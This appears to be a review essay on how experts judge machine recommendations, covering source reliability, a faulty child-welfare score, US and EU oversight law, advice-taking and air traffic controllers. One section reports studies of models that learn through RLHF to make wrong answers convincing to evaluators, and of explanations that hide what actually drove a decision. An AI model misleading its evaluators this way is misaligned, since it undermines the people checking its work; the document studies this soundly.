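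Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that lay participants rated a source as less reliable after it supported an unlikely claim, then as more reliable once further sources agreed. The ratings fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as a poor school. The experiment didn't test experts or machine recommendations, but it suggests that people can revise their opinion of a source without formal calculation.

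Agreement between sources can even make an odd claim more credible than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*. Two unreliable sources will often agree by chance when there are only two possible answers, but they will hardly ever pick the same rare disease out of a hundred.

All this requires the sources to be independent. Asking the same machine twice about the cyclist would raise the probability of the reduced dose only to 0.53, and even that assumes that an unreliable machine makes a new guess each time. If it repeats its first answer, the second answer adds no evidence. Two language models trained on much the same text might provide more evidence than one source but less than two independent ones.

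### What the argument needs from the expert and the machine

The doctor's initial probabilities have to be well calibrated, because the formula can't correct them. When she thinks a dose is 80% likely to be right, it should be right about 80% of the time. Suppose she gives the reduced dose an 80% chance of being right for frail patients like the woman of 91, but it is right for only 40% of them. When the machine recommends it, her confidence in the machine rises to 0.79, although it should fall slightly, to 0.65. She becomes 96% sure of the dose when she should be 79% sure.

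Ferrario proposes a more general standard, under which confidence in a machine is justified only if it comes from a way of assessing the machine that tends to make people's confidence match its actual trustworthiness. By that standard, a doctor who is right about one system by luck is not justified in her confidence. Ferrario also notes that a system's accuracy can fall after release, for instance when new drugs come into use, so an assessment that was sound last year might not be now.

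The machine's errors also mustn't be selected to look plausible. If an unreliable machine asserts each claim exactly as often as the expert would expect it to be true, *a* equals *h* every time and R stays at *r*. She then learns nothing about the machine's reliability from the plausibility of its claims. She would still have her own view of the case, but she should give it less weight against the machine's. For the cyclist, the probability that the reduced dose is right would rise to 0.73 instead of 0.39, and overruling the recommendation would be a mistake. If the machine's errors were more conventional than the truth, an odd recommendation would be evidence that the machine is reliable.

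Caution is also warranted when someone learns about a source by comparing its reports with their own beliefs. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that received ten reports on a claim from one source and revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after each report. Some agents used a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which also allows for sources that are systematically wrong. Agents that started with no idea whether the claim was true ended up hardly more accurate than an agent whose trust never changed.

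An expert has some idea of how often a given kind of claim is true, so the more relevant simulations are those in which the agents knew this rate. Knowing it helped agents using Olsson's model to estimate the source's reliability, especially when the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. They also became noticeably more accurate when the source was wrong more often than right. But when the source was highly reliable and the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, they did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because their expectations were so strong that the reports had almost no effect on their beliefs. The simulations suggest that good background knowledge is more useful for detecting an unreliable source than for learning from a reliable one.

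### Judging the argument instead of the adviser

Besides judging whether a recommendation fits the case, an expert can read the reasons given for it, where she has an advantage over someone outside the field. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how lay people should evaluate experts' testimony and decide which of two rival experts to believe. He wrote about human experts, but the problem is similar when the adviser is a machine.

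Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. A listener who understands the subject can be justified directly, by judging whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. A novice often can't judge either, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other avoids them, and infer that the first probably knows more. This justification is indirect because it depends on signs of the speaker's competence. Novices can also consider the speaker's credentials, possible biases and past record, and what other experts think.

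The machine's explanation for giving the 91-year-old woman the smaller dose cited her age, weight and kidney function. A pharmacist who knows the cut-offs can check these reasons and see that two of the three fail. The patient's daughter would have to judge the explanation by how confident and professional it sounds, which is almost worthless as evidence because a language model can sound that way about either dose.

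This is probably the best argument for involving experts, but it has limits. The junior doctor who doesn't remember the cut-offs is closer to the daughter's position than to the pharmacist's, despite her medical degree. Expertise in medicine also doesn't make someone an expert on the machine. A pharmacist can recognize a bad argument for a dose, but she may have only indirect signs of how often the machine is wrong, such as a certificate or a published accuracy figure. If the machine displays only a score, she has no argument to judge and must rely on what she knows about the case.

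### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally provided a test of expert judgement in real decisions. When someone calls about possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

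The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the information that went into the score. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, leaving 11,802 referrals.

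The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but their choice of cases changed. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the fault had made the risk look too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. When a case should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

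The later investigations suggest that these were good decisions. In the same 11-to-15 range, social workers accepted the family for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes are better evidence than agreement with the recalculated score, which is only what a working version of the tool would have displayed. But they still depend on another professional's judgement, and they leave out the families that nobody investigated.

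Besides the score, the screeners had the caller's allegations and could open the county's records, where the information the tool had misread as zero was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, and they ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

This case meets the argument's conditions unusually well because the screeners had good independent information and a database fault does not tend to produce errors that look right to an experienced screener. It would be a harder test if the machine's mistakes came from the same misleading facts that would fool the screener.

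It is also unclear how the screeners avoided the errors, because the study is retrospective and has no record of what each screener looked at or thought. Some may have found a score implausibly low for the family described on the phone. Others may have checked the records, or decided from the call and paid little attention to the score. The study shows that experts with their own information can limit the damage from a faulty tool, but not that these screeners did so by judging plausibility.

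The protection was also incomplete. Screeners still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, though, and having to get a supervisor's approval discouraged screeners from closing a case. When a score was too high but below the top range, there was no clear sign that screeners corrected the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar imbalance among judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones. Experts may therefore notice errors in one direction more readily than in the other.

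### How US and EU law rely on the expert

Lawmakers have built the same idea into rules for AI. In the United States, an amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has, since December 2016, exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E), the software must enable the clinician to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions can't qualify even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

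The condition is close to Goldman's direct justification. Displaying the apixaban patient's values beside the cut-offs would meet the condition, but displaying only "2.5 mg" would not. Under the law, however, the software only has to make the review possible, and the doctor doesn't have to carry it out.

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the human overseer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

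These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and helping judges research and apply the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

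Article 14 thus depends on expert judgement but also addresses automation bias, one of the main ways that judgement fails. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since a doctor can understand it well and still find the smaller dose sensible for a frail woman of 91. Neither the US condition nor Article 14 specifies what share of wrong recommendations the people in charge must catch.

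## The case that convincing advice misleads

The screeners in Allegheny County had an advantage that many experts lack, because the errors they saw came from a database fault, which doesn't favour errors that look right. But developers train language models partly on what people approve of, which can make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

The argument that convincing advice misleads starts with the claim that a machine can learn to produce whatever people find convincing. Its wrong answers then begin to resemble its right ones, so someone who judges answers by how they look will accept both at about the same rate.

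### When wrong answers look like right ones

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An expert accepts every recommendation that looks plausible to her, including 90% of the right ones. How much her judgement helps depends on how many of the wrong ones look plausible too:

| Share of wrong recommendations that look plausible | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted recommendations that are right |
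|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| 60% | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| 90% | 72 | 18 | 80% |

In the top row, she rejects 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and eight right ones. In the bottom row, 80% of the recommendations she accepts are right, the same share as if she had accepted everything, and eight of the ten she rejects are also right. This row corresponds to the case in Bovens and Hartmann's model where R stays at *r*, so the plausibility of a recommendation gives her no information about the machine's reliability either.

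The machine's advice may still be good. If it were right 99% of the time and a doctor couldn't tell its few mistakes from its correct advice, she would still do well to follow it. But her approval would add no safety, which is a problem if her hospital relies on her to catch the mistakes.

For the advice to mislead an expert, its wrong answers must also look right to her. A machine trained to convince people who know less than she does may make mistakes that fool them but not her.

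### How mistakes become convincing

One cause of convincing but wrong advice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human approval. People rate or compare a model's answers, developers build a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a mistake, the answer containing it can score as well as a correct one, so the training also rewards mistakes that raters miss.

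In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more misleading, even when nobody intends it to. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions and programming tasks were correct. The training made the model better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, meaning how often they passed a wrong answer as right, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The time limit probably made mistakes harder to catch, but many experts at work also have only a few minutes.

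A second cause is that a system can choose an answer first and then produce an explanation to fit it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how this could happen in software that classifies text in two stages. The first stage highlights some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so researchers had accepted the highlights as a faithful explanation of the prediction.

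In an example invented by Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it's so short. The software's first stage has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and its developers have also trained it to imitate the highlights that people choose. People wouldn't give a country's name as their reason, so the first stage highlights "disappointed", and the second stage classifies the review as negative. A reader sees a sensible reason for the mistake, although the country's name decided the outcome.

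They also tested whether highlights could carry hidden information by training a separate classifier to recover the software's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. It recovered 69% of the decisions on one set of film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that nothing in the design ruled out the software using the positions to reach its decisions, though it doesn't prove that the software did so.

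Chatbots usually explain their answers in prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. If it recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 91-year-old woman and mentions her age, weight and kidneys, it may mention them because explanations of reduced doses usually do.

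The third cause is that readers often treat fluent, detailed writing as a sign of competence. This is fairly sensible with human advisers, because someone who knows no pharmacology would struggle to write a detailed justification for a dose. But a language model can write one just as easily for either dose.

Detail can also persuade people when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with online survey participants in which AI systems changed opinions on UK policy more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Misleading a specialist is a different task, however, because it means getting a false claim past someone who knows the subject,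 whereas members of the public can be persuaded by true claims or by false ones they have no way to recognise.

### Should developers aim for convincing explanations?

Researchers disagree about whether it is good for a machine's explanation to be convincing. They usually call this quality plausibility, although it is closer to persuasiveness than to how well a recommendation fits the case. They measure it by asking people to rate the explanation or by comparing it with a person's.

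Jacovi and Goldberg argue strongly against training systems to give convincing explanations. In their view, users want an explanation so that they can understand how the system reached its decision and judge for themselves whether the steps were sensible. Training the system to convince them is a different goal, and the two conflict whenever the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference to that between an innocent mistake and a lie. They had already warned in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

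*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared several language models and found that those with more plausible explanations tended to score higher on a test of faithfulness. If that held generally, a convincing explanation would be a reason to think the machine had described its reasoning accurately. But the sample was small, and the plausibility ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from people. A correlation across models also doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

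Faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models. One common test removes the words an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for language models, which can answer the same question differently on different runs or change an answer because of a missing comma.

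They conclude that language models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible and may not be faithful, but can still be useful. They suggest treating these explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of what happened inside the machine. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This is not entirely consistent with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

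The display of a patient's three values beside the apixaban cut-offs suggests a way to resolve this. A doctor can use it to check the dose even if the machine chose the dose in some other way. For that decision, the values and cut-offs only need to be correct and enough to determine the dose. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to know how the machine will behave with the next patient, or whether it relies on something it shouldn't, like the country's name in the film review. But if she lacks the time or knowledge to evaluate an argument, only its persuasiveness can influence her.

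### Two experiments with lay participants

Two experiments published in May 2026 tested how machine-written explanations affect people's decisions. Neither recruited experts.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose participants who would struggle to check a model's answers. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

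The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not record how R1 had reached its answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
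|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", making people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support a weaker claim. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so the 3.8-point rise is about four answers and could easily be chance. The traces hardly changed how often people accepted wrong answers.

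The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, which Palod and colleagues attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. It was 43.9% among those who saw one-sided arguments and lowest, at 40.9%, among those who saw two-sided arguments.

The helpfulness ratings fit the argument better. Participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces, although only the traces came from the model that had produced the answers. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). A convincing trace may have led people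 to accept the answer. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, directly varied how persuasive explanations were. Their 320 online participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each of 20 cases, they saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw explanations that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive way. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

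The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical significance, and extremely persuasive ones produced no clear increase, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

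If a machine is right about 70% of the time, following it more often, on right and wrong predictions alike, should make people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found a likely reason why accuracy didn't improve. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. Neutral explanations had the clearest effect on reliance, so a few sentences of ordinary reasons, without persuasive language, may be enough to make people less discerning.

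### Does the argument apply to experts?

People who trust expert judgement can reply that most of these experiments did not test it. Palod and colleagues chose participants because they could not solve the problems, and Marusich and colleagues chose tasks that needed no special knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that a doctor may notice flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing because of its technical terms.

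Palod and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. Among participants who saw only answers, those who said they knew it judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The groups were small, and participants rated their own knowledge, but a gap that large suggests knowing the subject helps a great deal.

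The reply is weaker when the expert lacks the knowledge that would expose the mistake, like the junior doctor who doesn't remember the apixaban cut-offs. Experiments on explanations given to clinicians address this more directly. Outside medicine, researchers have judged machine-generated ideas in their own field, and lawyers have filed machine-generated citations in court.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

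Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether researchers can recognise a good research idea before anyone carries it out. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored written proposals for research on language models without knowing whether each came from a human researcher or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they scored the agent's ideas higher.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, 24 from machines and 19 from humans, assigned at random within topics the researchers had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

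| Mean score, from 1 to 10 | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Reviewers had expected the machine ideas to work better than the human ideas by more than a point, but they worked slightly worse. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be chance, but the study does show that the machine ideas lost their initial advantage once people tried them.

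The reviewers' comments suggest why. Many who read only a proposal assumed the method would work when they scored it. Reviewers who saw results noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, and doubted whether a method would work elsewhere. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked these problems. Some machine proposals also called for more work than was practical. In six of them, the researchers replaced evaluations by human judges with automatic ones to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the overall finding.

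The reviewers knew the field and still overrated the machine's proposals, so their forecasts are better evidence for the argument than the lay experiments are. Their average forecast of effectiveness for human ideas was almost exactly right. Perhaps a well-worked-out proposal is a better sign of effectiveness when it comes from a researcher than when it comes from a language model, because the researcher's proposal reflects experience of what works.

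However, the reviewers were not good at predicting which individual ideas in either group would turn out well. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were weakly correlated in most cases, and the most exciting machine proposals tended to become the less exciting projects. Different people gave the two sets of scores, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the model that generated the machine ideas dates from 2024. Predicting the result of an untried experiment is also harder than many professional judgements, because nobody can look up the answer.

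### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers can at least look up whether a cited case exists. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Three years later, lawyers were still making the same mistake. In February 2026, Judge Failla of the federal court in New York ruled against a defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute. She found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of his briefs did not exist, according to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. When the court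 ordered him to explain, he submitted another false citation. Judge Failla entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Such cases are now common. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented material, usually citations. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

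Most of the people involved were not experts, however. Legal Reader cites a LawDistrict analysis that found people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases. The rest still include hundreds of filings, but the list can't show how often lawyers fall for invented citations, because it leaves out everyone who noticed a false citation before filing, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

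It is also unclear whether the lawyers found the citations convincing. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* didn't check them, so he may never have formed a judgement. An invented citation can contribute to this neglect because it has party names, a court and a date like any other, and a hurried reader has no obvious reason to look it up. Specialised research tools may give lawyers more confidence, but they make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% for tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering.

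In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misleading descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A search will usually expose an invented case, but someone has to read the opinion to discover that a real case doesn't support the point. Courts have therefore probably missed more of the misdescribed cases, and a lawyer who checks only that each case exists would miss them too.

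Sometimes the writing does show that AI was used. In another New York case, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), a magistrate judge recognised "telltale signs" of AI drafting in a brief. It had odd formatting and jumbled sentences, and it still contained a line where the AI tool offered a "more coherent version of the text". An experienced reader can see that something is wrong with such a brief but still has to look up the cases to find out which ones are real.

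## The case that experts reject good advice because it looks wrong

Experts can reject good advice from a machine, just as lawyers who file invented citations accept bad advice. The 58-year-old cyclist's weight and creatinine call for a reduced dose of apixaban, but his doctor is inclined to overrule that recommendation because the cyclist looks too healthy for it. If experts regularly reject good advice for this reason, a machine will change few of their decisions, especially in the cases where it could help most.

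A recommendation can correct an expert's mistake only if it disagrees with the expert's first answer. But the expert believes that answer is right, so the disagreement makes the recommendation look wrong.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have studied this mostly with lay people and human advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for the habit of giving another person's opinion less weight than one's own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to estimate the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

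Yaniv measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = (distance from first estimate to final estimate) ÷ (distance from first estimate to advice)

A student who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who averages it with their own estimate scores 0.5. The mean score was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had a mean score below 0.5, although their advisers were about as accurate as they were.

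One question was when the Suez Canal opened. In Yaniv's illustration, a student says 1905 and an adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is off by a year and a half. A student who gave the advice the typical weight of 0.27 would answer about 1885 and be off by 16 years.

Averaging works this well only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the adviser had said 1890, the average would be off by 28.5 years, halfway between the two errors. The average is never further off than that, so someone who doesn't know which of two estimates is better should usually average them.

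An expert should give more than half the weight to an adviser that is more accurate than she is. Suppose her estimates have a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 units and a machine's have a typical error of 5, neither tends to err high or low, and their errors are independent. Her typical error is lowest, at about 4.5, when she gives the machine a weight of 0.8. At a weight of 0.27 it is about 7.4, which is worse than the 5 she would get by copying the machine.

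Yaniv's students lost much less, because their advisers were no better than they were. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, which cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that increasing the weight they gave it by 0.17 on every question would have improved accuracy by only another 3 to 6%, too little to be statistically significant.

### Advice that is far from the first opinion

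In a second experiment, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each student's first estimate. He also split the students into a more knowledgeable half and a less knowledgeable half, based on how accurate their first estimates were.

| Weight given to advice | Near (24 years away on average) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
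| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, but the others showed no such pattern. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, and those who know more can recall more reasons. If that is right, an expert might discount a machine's surprising recommendation even if she has no dislike of machines. The explanation also suggests that showing her the machine's reasons could help, though they could equally persuade her of something false.

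Discounting advice is sometimes right. In a third experiment, with 76 students, half the advice pointed towards the true date and half pointed away from it. When the advice was far from their own estimate, the more knowledgeable students moved 27% of the way towards it if it pointed towards the truth and 18% if it pointed away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but they still discounted the good advice heavily.

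Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that people give little weight to very near advice as well as to very distant advice. With near advice, they often kept their first estimate but became more confident in it. They still responded to distant advice, moving their estimates further as the distance grew, though by a smaller share of that distance. Yaniv's figures fit this, since his more knowledgeable students moved their estimates roughly 8 years towards near advice and 16 years towards far advice.

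In many professional decisions, though, experts can't choose an option between their own judgment and the machine's recommendation. After seeing the machine's recommendation, the cyclist's doctor may become much less sure of the standard dose and still prescribe it.

### Air traffic controllers and their own solutions

It is hard to show that experts reject advice because it is unfamiliar. Experts are usually right, so advice that resembles their own judgement is also more likely to be right, and a researcher can't easily tell whether they accepted it because it was familiar or because it was correct. Researchers can separate the two in air traffic control, because two controllers can often solve the same problem differently and both keep the aircraft apart.

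*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment that Westin ran with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst, first published in 2014. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees near the end of their training, directed simulated traffic in two-minute scenarios. Each scenario contained a planned conflict, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude.

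In the first week the controllers solved the conflicts without help. The researchers used each scenario four times, but rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it. In the fourth week the same controllers received recommendations from what they took to be an automated adviser, but these were all replays of human solutions. Half were the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half were a colleague's, which also worked but differed in which aircraft to move or how to move it. The controllers had 15 seconds to respond, and in interviews afterwards they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

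They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

The colleagues' solutions were safe too, so the 18-point gap can't come from controllers catching dangerous advice. Controllers could check this themselves, because the display marked the headings that would bring the selected aircraft into conflict within the next eight minutes. The recommendations differed in how closely they resembled the controller's own way of working, so the gap is close to a pure effect of plausibility, with accuracy held constant.

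This isn't a perfectly clean example, because two workable solutions need not be equally good. A colleague's solution might have involved a longer detour, and some controllers may have rejected it for that reason. The rejections also did no obvious harm, since a controller who turned down one safe solution could use another, but rejecting the machine's solution would do harm when it is better than the controller's own.

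The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain why they rejected 43% of their colleagues'. By a rough estimate, it accounts for 18 of those 43 percentage points. Westin later found that controllers solve the same conflict consistently in broad terms, such as whether to steer one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but vary in details such as whether to turn left or right. Some replays may therefore no longer have matched what the controller would have done that day. Traffic mattered about as much as resemblance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate them when busy.

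*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a 2015 conference paper by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, reported a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers that gave much weaker results. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of their 20 recommendations. The researchers had told participants that every recommendation would solve the conflict, and some participants said afterwards that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. The evidence that controllers are more likely to accept a recommendation because it resembles their own style therefore comes mainly from the sixteen at Shannon.

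This agrees with research on advice more generally. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), concludes that people make more use of advice from an adviser they see as similar to themselves, whether a person or a machine. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new system could imitate each controller at first, then gradually introduce better solutions once the controller trusts it. That might overcome the first rejections, but Westin also warns that a system built to resemble its user can gain trust unrelated to its performance. A developer could use the same technique to make bad advice acceptable.

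### Psychologists, pathologists and radiologists

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental health professionals and psychology students read cases along with assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind) from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

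Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. But accepting a recommendation that matches one's own diagnosis doesn't change the diagnosis, and a competent psychologist has some reason to trust a machine more when it agrees with her. The study compared advice that matched the psychologist's diagnosis with advice that differed from it, without comparing right and wrong advice. Bashkirova and Krpan themselves note that practitioners who judge this way could correct a faulty system.

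The harm is easier to see when the expert and the machine make the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with help from AI. When the AI's estimate resembled an expert's flawed estimate, the expert's final answer tended to follow the AI more closely. The researchers see this as false confirmation, in which a wrong recommendation reassures someone who is already wrong. Time pressure seemed to weaken the effect. Reassurance may not explain the whole pattern, though, because a pathologist who simply kept her first estimate would also end up close to advice that resembled it. Schultze and colleagues found more direct evidence that agreement reassures, since people who kept their estimates became more confident after receiving advice close to those estimates, but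 their experiments did not involve pathologists.

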